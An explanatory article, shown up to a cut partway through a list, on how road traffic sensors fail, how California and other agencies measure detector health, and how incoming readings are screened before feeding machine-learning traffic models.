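# Sensor Faults, Missing Data and Changing Traffic: Keeping Machine-Learning Traffic Management Accurate

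## What road sensors measure and what machine learning does with the data

Traffic management is the day-to-day running of a road network, which includes timing signals, limiting how fast vehicles join a freeway from its ramps, posting travel times and sending crews to crashes. Agencies do this from control centres, which rely mostly on sensor data because operators can watch only a small part of the network at once. For decades, agencies and researchers have also used machine learning, software that learns rules from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Machine-learning models forecast congestion, choose signal timings and fill gaps in road data. Errors in the sensor readings carry through to their results, and an initially accurate model can become less accurate when sensors fail or traffic changes.

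### Detectors and probe data

A detector is a fixed device that senses vehicles at one point on the road. The classic kind is the loop detector, a wire coil in the pavement whose inductance (an electrical property that nearby metal alters) changes when a vehicle is above it. *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007), which describes California's freeway data system, reported that loops supplied 95% of the data that road agencies and traffic analysts used worldwide. Radar and cameras have since taken over some of this work, partly because crews can mount them beside or above the road without cutting the pavement. Probe data, the speeds and travel times that phones or vehicles report while moving in traffic, need no roadside equipment.

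The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022) describes what each type of detector senses and where it performs poorly. The agency's older review *Travel Time on Arterials and Rural Highways* does the same for Bluetooth readers.

| Source | Measures directly | What software works out from it | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detector | Whether a vehicle is above the coil, and for how long | Speed, if there is only one loop | Traffic wears the wire, and repair closes the lane |
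| Radar | Microwaves that bounce off vehicles; in Doppler models the shift in frequency gives speed | Vehicle counts and lengths | A vehicle can hide the one beside it; Doppler models miss stopped vehicles |
| Camera | Images | Counts, occupancy, speed, vehicle type | Rain, snow, shadows, nightfall, dirt on the lens |
| Bluetooth reader | The address of a device within about 100 m, and the time | Travel time and average speed between two readers | Catches a small share of vehicles, and sometimes devices in a nearby car park |
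| Probe data | Position and time of a phone or vehicle, often its speed | Travel time; vehicle counts only by scaling up a sample | Thin coverage of quiet roads |

Some agencies classify data from Bluetooth readers as probe data. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Probe Data and Transportation Statistics* (2026) treats the two separately because a probe determines its own location, whereas a Bluetooth reader assigns its own fixed position to any device it detects.

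For modelling, the more important difference is whether a sensor counts vehicles or samples them. A loop counts nearly every vehicle in its lane but gives no information about the road between it and the next loop, which in California is generally half a mile (0.8 km) away. Probe data cover that stretch but come from only some of the vehicles. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *BTS Transportation Probe Data Guide*, connected cars send their position every one to five seconds, but they over-represent places where people favour certain makes. An agency that has replaced its loops with probe data will therefore know traffic speeds quite well but volumes much less well.

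Loops also count vehicles most accurately. The Federal Highway Administration's *Methodologies to Measure and Quantify Transportation Management Center Benefits* (2012) compiled field tests in which loops miscounted by 0.1 to 3%, overhead radar by 2 to 13.8% and a camera system by 5%. Newer radar and cameras may well do better. These figures come from tests, so they don't measure how accurately sensors count after years of use on a motorway.

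### Flow, occupancy and speed

Flow is the number of vehicles passing a point per unit of time. Occupancy is the share of time during which a vehicle is above the detector. A single loop measures both, and it does not measure speed. Two loops a short, known distance apart do, from the delay between a vehicle reaching one and reaching the other, but most of California's loops were single when Bickel and colleagues wrote. For a single loop, software has to estimate:

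speed = flow × effective vehicle length ÷ occupancy

Effective length is the vehicle's length plus the length of the loop's detection zone. With a flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, an effective length of 6.5 m and an occupancy of 12%, the estimated speed is 1,800 × 6.5 ÷ 0.12 = 97,500 metres an hour, or 97.5 km/h.

Following one vehicle makes the formula less mysterious. At 97.5 km/h it travels about 27 metres a second, so its 6.5 m clear the loop in 0.24 seconds. In an hour 1,800 such vehicles cover the loop for 432 seconds, which is 12% of 3,600. The formula runs that sum backwards. (The *Traffic Monitoring Guide* describes the division the wrong way round, as occupancy over volume. Anyone who codes from that sentence gets a number that rises as traffic slows.)

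The speed estimate depends on vehicle length, which a single loop cannot measure. Minnesota assumed 22 feet (6.7 m) everywhere, according to the Federal Highway Administration's 2012 compilation. On Interstate 80 near San Francisco, Bickel and colleagues found that the average length in the outer lane rose and fell through the day with the share of trucks. Suppose trucks raise the true average from 6.5 m to 7.5 m while the software still assumes 6.5 m. The software then estimates 84.5 km/h for traffic moving at 97.5 km/h, and the data fed to a forecasting model show a slowdown that never happened. To correct for this, California stored a separate length for each lane at each station for every five-minute period of the week.

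Even a good average fails when few vehicles pass, because two or three trucks change the mix. Around one in the morning, the Interstate 80 estimate rose to 120 mph (193 km/h) and then fell to 30 mph (48 km/h), while the real speed stayed near 64 mph (103 km/h). Bickel and colleagues reduced these swings by blending each new five-minute estimate with the previous result. The new estimate gets a weight of N ÷ (N + 50), where N is the number of vehicles, so it counts for two-thirds of the result when 100 vehicles pass and one-sixth when 10 do.

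Variation in vehicle speed, as well as vehicle length, causes errors in single-loop speed estimates. *An Enhancement to Speed Estimation with Single Loops* compares these estimates with double-loop measurements and attributes most of the error to the variation in speed. The formula treats all vehicles in an interval as moving at the same speed, but their speeds differ in stop-and-go traffic.

### From the loop to the model

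A wire connects the loop to electronics in a roadside cabinet, which detect many times a second whether a vehicle is present. According to *Vehicle Detection*, a manual page for Minnesota's traffic-management software, IRIS, each stored 30-second reading consists of a vehicle count and an occupancy score between 0 and 1,800. The traffic in the worked example would appear as 15 vehicles and a score of 216. Multiplying 15 by the 120 half-minutes in an hour gives the example's flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour.

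In California, according to Bickel and colleagues, the cabinet sends its readings to the district's control centre over a leased phone line or the state's own fibre. A computer there converts them to a common format and writes them to two databases, one for the operators and one for the Performance Measurement System (PeMS), the statewide archive. Nearly 40,000 detectors now feed that archive, according to *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*, a page from Caltrans, the state's transport department.

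A loop detector that reports every 30 seconds should deliver 2,880 readings a day. Agencies generally combine these into 288 five-minute values before feeding them to a model. Readings can be lost when a wire breaks, the cabinet loses power or the phone line drops. They can also arrive too late for a live forecast, but a reading that arrived ten minutes late looks the same in the archive as one that arrived on time. A developer who tests a model only on the archive will therefore tend to overestimate how well it will perform in live use.

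### What the models do

Researchers study short-term forecasting more than any other task. A typical model takes the last hour of readings from many detectors and predicts flow or speed at each one five minutes to an hour ahead.

Travel-time estimation turns speeds at points into minutes along a route. The method of Bickel and colleagues is simple enough to follow by hand. Divide the length of each stretch by its present speed and add up the results: 10 km at 100 km/h and 5 km at 50 km/h make 12 minutes. This sum predicts well for a driver who leaves now, and less well for one who leaves in an hour, when the average of past days at that time of day does better. The learned part combines the two sources of information:

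forecast = a + b × present travel time

Here a and b are fitted to data from past days, separately for each time of day and each delay before departure. If a is 4 minutes and b is 0.9, a current travel time of 12 minutes gives a forecast of 14.8 minutes. Neural networks work in a similar way, but with millions of fitted numbers instead of two. They share this method's main weakness, because their fitted numbers also describe the days used in the fit.

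In signal control, a learned controller tries many timings in a simulator and keeps those that shorten queues, but real corridors often use simpler methods. *Data Quality in Traffic Management* (Petkani, Tzanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a control centre in Thessaloniki that chooses among five prepared signal plans without machine learning. Every six minutes, its software compares flow and speed on the monitored links with fixed thresholds. The corridor gets the off-peak plan only if every link has low flow and high speed; otherwise it gets the peak plan. The paper's learned component, a neural network trained on past readings, fills short gaps in the data before the software applies the thresholds. PeMS used learning for a similar purpose in 2007, filling gaps with regressions fitted to the past readings of neighbouring loops. In both systems, a model's errors reach drivers through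 a rule or a published number, which makes them harder to trace.

Incident detection uses traffic data to identify crashes and breakdowns, typically from high occupancy upstream and light traffic downstream. Bickel and colleagues reported in 2007 that attempts to do this with loop data had failed because of false alarms. A thousand loops produce 2.88 million readings a day, so a method that raises a false alarm once in 100,000 readings still sends operators about 29 false alarms a day. Probe data have since improved incident detection enough for the US National Academies to list it among agencies' real-time uses of such data.

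### Training, testing and the size of an error

Each of these models goes through training, testing and deployment. In training, a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit past data as closely as possible. In testing, the developer runs the model on data that was not used in training, ideally from later dates. If the test days were chosen at random, the model could be trained on a Tuesday and Thursday and tested on the Wednesday between them, which can overstate how accurate it will be on future traffic. In deployment, the model receives live readings, usually with its parameters fixed.

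The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and measured values. Suppose a model predicts speeds of 50, 62 and 80 km/h and the detector then measures 54, 60 and 71. The gaps are 4, 2 and 9, and the mean absolute error is 15 ÷ 3 = 5 km/h.

An average of this kind can hide larger errors in the hours that matter most. The I-95 Corridor Coalition, a group of road agencies on the US East Coast, tested probe speeds over nearly 24,000 hours of data, and the Federal Highway Administration tabulated the results. The average absolute error was 2.8 mph (4.5 km/h). In traffic slower than 30 mph (48 km/h) it was 5.3 mph (8.5 km/h), but such traffic made up only 3.4% of the hours, so it had little effect on the overall average. Similarly, a forecasting model can score well overall by accurately predicting conditions on empty roads at night.

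The error is also calculated against what the detector reported. If a loop detector misses one vehicle in ten, a model that reproduces the undercount exactly has an error of zero.

### Four different problems

If the phone line fails from eight to nine in the morning, 120 readings never arrive. Completeness, the share of expected readings that arrive, falls to 2,760 out of 2,880, or 95.8%. IRIS marks missing readings with −1. Recording them as 0 would falsely show an empty road during rush hour.

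*Some readings are impossible.* For example, a loop might report 40 vehicles in 30 seconds, which would be 4,800 an hour in one lane. IRIS treats any 30-second count of 38 or more as a fault. Such readings lower validity, the share of received readings that pass plausibility checks, but not completeness, because the readings still arrive.

Some sensor readings are plausible but wrong. For example, a technician raises a loop's sensitivity so that it will detect motorcycles, and it starts detecting cars in the next lane too. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) calls this fault splashover. The loop might report 17 vehicles when 15 passed, and checking each reading against a limit won't catch the error because 17 is a plausible count. A consistent error in one direction is called a measurement bias.

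Traffic can change while sensors continue to measure it correctly. For example, after a bypass opens, a loop that used to count 15 vehicles in 30 seconds at rush hour might count only 9. A model fitted to the previous year's data would keep forecasting 15. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives.

A damaged loop that misses six of fifteen vehicles also reports 9. Nobody can distinguish the damaged loop from the bypass by that count alone, yet they call for opposite responses. The bypass calls for refitting the model to recent data. Refitting it to the damaged loop's data builds the undercount into the model, and the model's error score then improves.

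## Establishing how many sensors work and why they fail

An agency needs to know which of its thousands of detectors work before it can ask whether one loop is damaged or a bypass has opened. To audit them, it lists the detectors that should exist, records each day which ones delivered usable data, and inspects the rest in the field. California has published results from each of these steps.

### Two official figures that disagree

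Every midnight, PeMS runs automatic tests on the day's readings from each detector and labels the detector good or failed for that day. A good label means enough readings arrived (completeness) and their values were plausible (validity), but PeMS doesn't check whether they were accurate. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) warned that the network would look significantly worse if it did.

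Caltrans publishes the share of good detectors in each district every quarter. The figures below are for the end of June 2025 and come from its *District 07 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) and the equivalent reports for Districts 03, 04, 05, 06, 08, 10, 11 and 12.

| District | Area | Loops in good condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Central Coast | 96.1% |
| 3 | Sacramento and the northern Sierra | 80.2% |
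| 6 | Fresno and Bakersfield | 77.9% |
| 10 | Stockton and Modesto | 73% |
| 12 | Orange County | 66% |
| 11 | San Diego and Imperial | 57% |
| 4 | San Francisco Bay Area | 52.7% |
| 8 | Riverside and San Bernardino (all detectors) | 50% |
| 7 | Los Angeles and Ventura | 23.2% |

In Los Angeles and Ventura, more than three in four loops were out of service. The district's report gives no cause. Caltrans still published a total of 9.08 billion vehicle miles for the district's freeways that quarter, so it presumably estimated a large share of the readings.

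The percentages may not be exact. The text of the District 8 report gives 50%, but its chart shows an average of 2,959 good detectors and 2,413 bad ones, which is 55% good. The Bay Area's figure is presented as an end-of-quarter figure, but it matches the quarter's average counts exactly (6,124 good, 5,495 bad). The District 5 report refers to one of its counties as "XX". These problems don't change the picture in Los Angeles, but a difference of a few points between two districts may mean nothing.

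Caltrans' *2025/26 Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a much better figure for the condition of California's traffic equipment. It reports that 80.0% of the state's transportation management systems were in good condition at the end of 2025, up from 78.8% a year earlier. The target is 90% by 2027. Caltrans says it is on track because of replacement projects already scheduled, but it would have to gain five percentage points a year after gaining 1.2 in 2025.

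The two measures count different things and test them differently. The asset measure covers more than 20,000 units, including message signs, cameras, traffic signals, ramp meters and weather stations. It counts a detection station as one unit, however many lanes it has, whereas PeMS assesses the loop in each lane separately. On the asset measure, a unit is good if it is within its expected life and consistently available, and poor if it is too old or has chronic downtime. A fully working loop can therefore belong to a station rated poor for its age. A recently installed station can be well within its expected life while one of its four loops sends no data.

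So 80.0% and 23.2% can both be correct. The asset measure helps an agency plan replacements. The PeMS figure, or its local equivalent, is more useful for judging how much real data a forecasting model receives.

### Checking the list of detectors

Each percentage depends on the software's list of detectors, which PeMS keeps in a configuration table. Rajagopal and Varaiya describe how PeMS treats a detector in the table as failed if it sends no data, and discards data sent under an identifier that isn't in the table. A single typing error in the table can therefore make PeMS count a nonexistent detector as failed and discard a real detector's readings.

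Such errors were common. Crews in Los Angeles and Ventura went to inspect 958 loops that had never worked and found that 137 belonged to lanes that did not exist. In the Bay Area, 73 of 867 such loops did. An auditor can find many of these cases without a site visit by comparing the table with aerial photographs and construction plans.

The list of detectors also changes over time, which alone can change the percentage that work. If 60 of 100 detectors work and the agency removes 20 broken ones from the list, the share rises from 60% to 75% without any repairs. In 2006 the Bay Area district disabled 982 detectors and added 584. According to the notes to Caltrans' *Quarterly Reports*, separate queries of PeMS can return different results for reasons that include disabled detectors, changes of detector type and configuration updates.

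An audit should report detector counts along with the share that work, because the share can also fall when the total grows. In San Diego, the recent decline reflects a real loss of working detectors. According to Caltrans, the average number of good detectors there fell from 2,604 to 2,370 between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the total stayed at 4,153.

### Measuring reliability over time

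A count for one day doesn't show whether the same detectors fail every day or different ones do. If a detector repeatedly works for 30 days and then fails for 10, its availability, the share of time it works, is 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%. A detector that repeatedly works for three days and then fails for one also has 75% availability. The two need different treatment because a crew has time to reach the first while it is broken, but the second will usually have recovered before anyone sets out.

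Rajagopal and Varaiya devised measures that separate such cases and applied them to PeMS's daily labels for three districts from January 2005 to March 2007.

- *Productivity* is the share of days on which a sensor works, which is availability counted in whole days. They plotted it for every sensor in a district, so that a good average could not hide a group of bad ones.
- *Stability* describes how often a sensor switches between working and failed. The first detector above switches 5 times in 100 days and the second 50 times. Fewer switches mean better stability.
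- *Lifetime* is the number of days in a row that a sensor works before it fails.
- *Fixing time* is the number of days in a row that it stays failed, whether or not anyone fixes it.

The measures are linked. If p is productivity and s is the number of switches per day, then over a long period:

average lifetime = 2p ÷ s

average fixing time = 2(1 − p) ÷ s

For the first detector, p is 0.75 and s is 0.05, which gives the 30 days and the 10 days. An auditor can calculate all of this in a spreadsheet with only a daily column of ones and zeros for each detector.

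### Loops that never work and loops that recover

The study is nearly twenty years old, and Caltrans has since replaced some of the equipment it covers. On a typical day in 2005, 60 to 65% of the state's sensors delivered reliable data. In the last months of that year, the share of failed sensors was about 40% in the Bay Area, 35% in Los Angeles and Ventura, and only 5% in San Diego. Most of the gap between San Diego and the other regions has since closed.

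Much of the difference between districts came from loops that never worked. In 2006, 25% of the Bay Area's loops failed every day of the year, compared with 16% in Los Angeles and Ventura and 4% in San Diego. For this count, Rajagopal and Varaiya treated a day without data as a repeat of the day before, so that a failed phone line would not be counted as a failed loop. In Los Angeles and Ventura, 21% of ramp sensors never worked, compared with 14% of those on the main lanes.

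In San Diego, 44% of loops never failed, compared with 4% in Los Angeles and Ventura and none in the Bay Area. Loops that were neither always working nor always broken failed and recovered, often several times and usually with no sign of repair. Excluding loops that never worked, the median loop in 2006 switched between working and failed 7 times per 100 days in the Bay Area, 3 times in Los Angeles and Ventura and once in San Diego. In the Bay Area, 61% of failures ended within a day, as did 48% in Los Angeles and Ventura and 49% in San Diego.

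Rajagopal and Varaiya blamed the communication network for most of the switching between working and failed states, because a broken wire doesn't repair itself overnight. They had good evidence. The most common sign of trouble was too few readings, and when they treated such days as communication failures and assumed that the loop itself was unchanged, the share of loops that never failed rose from 0 to 40% in the Bay Area and from 44 to 79% in San Diego. That assumption is generous, since a damaged controller can also lose readings. Even with it, one-day failures made up 42% of the remaining failures in the Bay Area and 50% in Los Angeles and Ventura, so some part of the roadside equipment was probably failing and recovering too.

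They could not establish why San Diego did so much better. They suspected a history of good maintenance there and of neglect in the other two districts.

### Failures that come in groups

A reading has to get through five parts of the system: the loop, the electronic card that reads it, the controller in the cabinet, the state's own line and the phone company's line. If each part works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others, the reading gets through about 95% of the time (0.99⁵).

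Even when each detector works most of the time, a model that needs many at once may often lack complete input. Suppose a model uses 20 detectors, each working 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all 20 work together only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. A model that cannot run without complete input would be unusable almost two-thirds of the time, even though 19 of its 20 detectors work on average.

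Detectors don't fail independently, because they share equipment. All the loops at a station connect to one cabinet, which has one power supply. In the network Rajagopal and Varaiya studied, up to 20 controllers could share a single phone line. With four loops on each of 20 controllers, one fault on that line would cut off data from 80 detectors.

Shared equipment greatly changes how often all the detectors work at once. If all the failures of the 20 detectors came from one cabinet, the full set would work 95% of the time instead of 36%, and the model would receive no data during the other 5%. Most networks fall between these two cases. If the detectors share a line that works 97% of the time, and each works 97.9% of the time when the line is up, each detector still delivers data 95% of the time. All 20 deliver data together about 63% of the time, and the whole group delivers nothing 3% of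 the time. If the detectors failed independently, they would almost never all fail at once. A developer who tests a model by deleting readings from randomly chosen detectors will therefore miss the most damaging failure, a complete loss of data along several kilometres of road.

Grouping also helps to locate a fault. If no detector on a line reports, PeMS marks the line as down. If one controller sends no data but others on its line do, PeMS marks that controller as down, which suggests a problem with the cabinet's power or connection. If one loop sends no data but others on its controller do, the likely causes are bad wiring or an error in the configuration table. Rajagopal and Varaiya used this reasoning to rule out controllers as the main cause of permanently dead loops in the Bay Area, where about 100 controllers had only dead loops in 2004 and about 600 had both dead and live ones.

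They also plotted the whole network on what they called a scope chart. Each row is a sensor, in the order a driver would pass them, and each column is a day. Red marks a working sensor, green a sensor fault and blue a day without data. A long horizontal blue streak means that one sensor's data is missing for many days. A vertical blue streak means that data is missing from many sensors on the same day, which separate loop faults would not produce. The chart probably takes the least effort of any diagnostic in the study, and PeMS adopted it.

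### What breaks

Software can narrow down where a fault is, but finding the physical cause usually takes a site visit. Between December 2005 and December 2006, Caltrans sent crews to suspect loops in two districts under a repair programme called the Detector Fitness Program. The table shows the share of the crews' records that listed each cause.

| Cause recorded | Bay Area | Los Angeles and Ventura |
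|---|---|---|
| Modem or detector card | 26.2% | 40.1% |
| Missing parts | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Bad or open loop | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| Construction site | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| No power | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Other | 3.7% | 11.6% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because some records list several causes and others, including a quarter of those from the Bay Area, list none. The figures are approximate because Rajagopal and Varaiya sorted the crews' free-text notes by keyword, but faults in the cabinet clearly outnumbered faults in the road.

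An open loop has a break in its circuit. Pavement failure is a common cause. As asphalt cracks and ruts, it stretches the wire until it snaps, and water that enters through old sealant damages the insulation. Heavy vehicles speed this up. On US-101 in the Bay Area, the outer lanes, where most trucks drive, had more permanently dead loops than the inner ones. Road crews also cut loops by accident when they mill off the old surface before repaving.

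Thieves pull copper cable out of roadside boxes and conduits, which can disable the sensors in every lane at a site in one night. In the data, this looks the same as a power cut or a failed modem. The length of the outage gives the first clue to the cause, because a power cut ends when the supply returns, while an outage from theft lasts until someone replaces the cable.

Crosstalk makes a loop count extra vehicles rather than miss them. Two neighbouring loops that run at nearly the same frequency can interfere with each other magnetically, so that a car above one registers at both. A technician can often fix this by setting the loops to different frequencies. The study's categories include neither theft nor crosstalk. Crews looking for dead loops would have had little reason to notice crosstalk, since an affected loop keeps sending data.

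### Why 9,310 visits achieved little

In the Detector Fitness Program, crews made 4,578 visits to 3,244 loops in the Bay Area and 4,732 visits to 3,192 loops in Los Angeles and Ventura. They reported fixing 33% of the loops in the Bay Area and 52% in Los Angeles and Ventura, where they could replace the loop itself at some sites. Rajagopal and Varaiya compared these claims with the daily labels before and after each visit, and concluded that the programme could raise productivity by about 10% at most and did not improve stability.

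The way Caltrans chose the loops explains part of this. It sent crews to loops that PeMS had labelled failed on a single day, and many of those were in a short outage that would have ended anyway. Suppose every detector on such a list behaves like the one in the earlier example, with a 1 in 10 chance of recovering on any failed day and a 1 in 30 chance of failing on any working day. Two weeks after the agency makes the list, about 65% of the detectors will be working without any repairs.

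A crew that arrives on that day and resets the equipment can honestly report a success. Only a comparison group protects against being misled by such reports. Here, the loops that crews visited but did not claim to have fixed served as the comparison group, and they improved too. The study's summary says they improved almost as much as the "fixed" loops, but its detailed analysis calls their improvement slight and that of the "fixed" loops very significant. Either way, the crews' records overstate what the visits achieved.

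The choice of loops also had the opposite fault, because between a quarter and a third of those visited had never worked, and crews could not repair most of these on the spot. Parts were missing, the loop was open, or the lane did not exist. To replace a loop, a contractor has to close the lane, saw slots into the pavement, lay new wire and connect it to the cabinet. Caltrans' *SR-24 Loop Detectors Project* in Oakland also involves resurfacing the road. Crews could not fix faults in the communication network by visiting the loop.

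Repair visits helped most when a loop had missing equipment or a faulty modem or card. Nobody could identify these loops in advance because the system could not diagnose faults remotely. Rajagopal and Varaiya recommended choosing which loops to visit by their record over many months, and giving low priority to repairing those that had never worked. They considered it better value to replace those loops, preferably with a different type of sensor.

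Crews visited 1,825 never-working loops and claimed to have fixed 157. Of those 157, 49 failed on at least 89 of the 90 days after the visit.

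## Screening incoming readings for faults

Once an agency knows which detectors should deliver data, it has to decide which readings to trust. Software applies a series of rules, usually starting with the simplest. Each rule can mistakenly accept a faulty reading, or reject a correct one because the traffic was unusual.

### Six dimensions of data quality

Since work carried out between 2002 and 2004, US agencies have described the quality of traffic data along six dimensions.

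| Dimension | Meaning | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely readings agree with a source assumed to be correct | A loop counts 90 vehicles where a video shows 100 |
| Completeness | The share of expected readings that arrive | A modem drops one reading in twenty |
| Validity | The share of received readings that pass plausibility checks | A loop reports an occupancy of 130% |
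| Timeliness | Whether readings arrive when users need them | Data for a five-minute forecast arrive after ten minutes |
| Coverage | How well the data represent the whole network | No ramp has a detector |
| Accessibility | How easily users can retrieve and use the data | An archive exports one detector at a time |

An agency can calculate completeness, validity and timeliness from the incoming data alone, but accuracy requires an independent measurement.

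### The checks in order

Software should check that all the readings arrived before adding them up. A five-minute flow is the sum of ten 30-second counts. If each count is 15 and three are missing, the sum falls from 150 to 105, and traffic appears to drop by 30%. Storing each reading's arrival time also lets a developer later reconstruct which data a live model had.

The next step is to check readings against physical limits. *Designing a Comprehensive Procedure for Flagging Archived Traffic Data* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2019) presents a sequence of checks for Wisconsin's archive, tried on one station on Interstate 94. The checks reject five-minute flows above 3,100 vehicles an hour per lane, speeds above 100 mph (161 km/h) and occupancies above 100%. Shorter intervals need looser flow limits, like the one IRIS applies to 30-second counts, because a tight group of cars can briefly exceed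 a rate that no lane sustains for five minutes.

The next checks compare flow, speed and occupancy with each other. A reading is suspect if one is zero and another is not, although 30-second data need some tolerance. Kwon (2020) explains in *Improve Traffic Volume Estimates from MnDOT's Regional Traffic Management Center* that a vehicle on the loop when an interval ends adds occupancy to that interval but is counted in the next.

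A stronger check calculates the vehicle length that the three values imply:

effective length = speed × occupancy ÷ flow

Rearranging the single-loop speed formula gives the average vehicle length, so traffic at 97.5 km/h with an occupancy of 12% and a flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour again gives 6.5 m. If a faulty detector reports a flow of 600 with the same speed and occupancy, the implied length is 19.5 m. Each value is ordinary alone, but Wisconsin's procedure rejects the combination because it accepts only lengths from 9 to 60 feet (2.7 to 18.3 m). Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this check found 77.2% of invalid data and basic checks found less than 30%. The check requires a separately measured speed, because on a single loop whose software estimates speed from an assumed vehicle length, the calculation returns that assumed length.

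Software finds stuck detectors by looking for values that repeat too often. Repeated zeros are harder to judge because an empty road produces them too. If vehicles arrive at random, averaging m per five minutes, the chance that none pass in a given interval is e⁻ᵐ. With an average of five vehicles, that chance is 0.7%, and the chance of more than two zeros in eight intervals is about 1 in 60,000. With an average of one vehicle, the chance of a zero is 37%, and only eight zeros out of eight would be suspicious. The Wisconsin procedure sets its limits this way, aiming to keep the chance of a false flag below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the lane is open, so a working detector fails the check during a closure.

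Deleting every zero would also be a mistake. Suppose six 30-second counts at night are 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0. They average 0.5, or 60 vehicles an hour. Without the zeros, the average is 1.5, or 180 vehicles an hour.

Readings can also be compared with the same detector's history. The Wisconsin procedure flags a reading if its speed differs by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) from the average of the readings just before and after it. For flow, the limit is 600 vehicles an hour. Both checks need the next reading, so in live use they add a five-minute delay. The procedure also flags a whole day if its flow profile has a correlation below 0.8 with the average profile of similar days that month. Correlation measures the profile's shape, not its size, so a detector that misses half the vehicles all day can still pass.

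The last check compares a detector's counts with those of its neighbours. Vehicles that pass one station must pass the next, leave by a ramp or still be on the road between them. If 800 m of three-lane road holds at most 300 vehicles, and the counts imply that 500 are there, at least one detector is miscounting. Chen and colleagues left such checks out of their procedure. These checks require information about ramps and road layout, and a mismatch does not show which detector is wrong.

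Of the 16,204 records flagged at the Wisconsin station, 41.4% were missing and 47.8% were repeated zeros. Implausible vehicle lengths accounted for 6.9%, speeds outside the expected range in congestion for 2.0%, and abrupt changes for 1.8%. The physical limits and the check for stuck occupancy flagged none. These shares depend on the order of the checks, because later checks skip any record that has already been flagged. They also don't measure accuracy, because nobody compared the flagged records with what had happened on the road.

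### California's daily test

A single 30-second reading is hard to judge. An occupancy of 50%, for example, could come from a queue or a fault. In *Freeway Performance Measurement System (PeMS)*, Chao Chen (2003), who is not the Chen who led the Wisconsin study, applied an older test of single readings from the University of Washington to one good loop and one bad loop in Los Angeles. With its default limits, the test rejected many readings from the good loop and accepted many from the bad one. Chen therefore designed a test that uses a whole day of readings.

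The test calculates four statistics from the 2,041 readings between 5 a.m. and 10 p.m. It excludes night readings because good and bad loops are harder to tell apart in light traffic.

| Statistic | The loop fails if it is | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Readings with zero occupancy | above 1,200 | 10 hours |
| Readings with some occupancy but zero flow | above 50 | 25 minutes |
| Readings with occupancy above 35% | above 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
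| Entropy of the occupancy readings | below 4 | – |

A loop that fails on any of the four counts as bad for the whole day. Entropy measures how varied the readings are:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of readings with occupancy x, and the sum covers every value that occurs.

Suppose a healthy loop produces 2,041 readings, with zero occupancy reported 141 times and 100 other values reported 19 times each. Three of those values are above 35%, giving 57 high readings, and six readings combine nonzero occupancy with zero flow. The loop passes the first three tests. The zeros make up a share of 0.069 of the readings and contribute 0.18 to the entropy. Each of the other values has a share of 0.0093, and together they contribute 4.35. The total entropy is 4.54, using natural logarithms, so the loop also passes the entropy test.

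Now suppose a loop reports 15 vehicles and an occupancy of 12% in every reading. It also passes the first three tests, scoring zero on each. But only one occupancy value occurs, so its share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the entropy is zero and the loop fails the entropy test.

Anyone programming the test should check the direction of the entropy rule. Chen writes that a loop fails if any statistic exceeds its threshold, and so do Bickel and colleagues. Applied to entropy, that rule would reject the healthy loop above and pass the stuck one. In Chen's results, one loop failed with entropy slightly below the threshold, which shows that low entropy is meant to indicate a fault. Chen also doesn't state the base of the logarithm. A threshold of 4 corresponds to about 55 equally common values with natural logarithms, but only 16 with base 2. An agency should therefore set this threshold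 using its own data.

Chen had no independent record of which loops worked, so the evaluation relied on inspecting plots by eye. The test rejected 142 loops on two Los Angeles freeways, and all of them looked bad. Of the roughly 500 it accepted, 14 looked doubtful. In a random sample of ten rejected loops in Orange County, one looked good.

PeMS runs the test at midnight, so live users have to rely on the previous day's label. That usually works, since 99% of good loops and 94% of bad ones kept their label the next day. But a loop that breaks at 6 a.m. still counts as good until midnight. Bickel and colleagues add that the test never flags a moderate number of bad readings from an otherwise good loop.

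The test can also reject working loops on quiet roads. If vehicles arrive at random, a lane with fewer than about 64 vehicles an hour will typically produce more than 1,200 zeros and fail. That is probably why a later version of PeMS, described by Varaiya (2008), has separate diagnostic routines for rural roads.

Other archives have used entropy in a similar way. *New Algorithms for Filtering and Imputation of Real-Time and Archived Dual-Loop Detector Data* describes using it to find stuck detectors along 63 km of Interstate 4 in Orlando.

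### What the PeMS labels suggest about the cause

By 2007, PeMS was sorting detectors into ten diagnostic states. The table follows the list given by Rajagopal and Varaiya.

| State | What PeMS finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Line Down | No detector on the communication line reports | A fault on the line |
| Controller Down | No detector on the controller reports | No power, or a broken link |
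| No Data | One detector is silent but others on its controller report | Bad wiring or a configuration error |
| Insufficient Data | Too few readings to test, while other detectors sent more | Lost transmissions or a damaged controller |
| Card Off | Too many readings of zero occupancy (zero flow on ramps) | The detector card is off |
| High Val | Too many occupancies above 70% (on ramps, counts above 20) | The detector is stuck on |
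| Intermittent | Too many readings with some occupancy but zero flow | The detector stays on after vehicles leave |
| Constant | The same non-zero occupancy keeps repeating | The detector is stuck at one value |
| Feed Unstable | The whole data feed failed, and the detector was already bad | Nothing new about the detector |
| Good | The detector passes every test | No fault found |

A state narrows down the cause but doesn't prove it. For instance, Chen attributed high occupancy with zero flow to a cut loop wire, while the 2007 list suggests a detector stuck on. A technician sent to the site should be prepared for either.

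PeMS may also label a detector "Good" on a day when the detector sent almost no data. When the data feed fails for much of a day, PeMS keeps the label of every detector that was previously good. Anyone choosing training data should therefore check completeness as well as the label.

### Separating faults from crashes and road works

Minnesota sorts its detectors into four levels: healthy, tolerable, impaired and nonfunctional. Kwon's software calculates 13 health parameters a day for each of about 7,800 detectors. Most of these count 30-second readings with a particular symptom:

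- error codes, which the system stores as negative flow or occupancy
- runs of zero flow or zero occupancy lasting at least ten minutes
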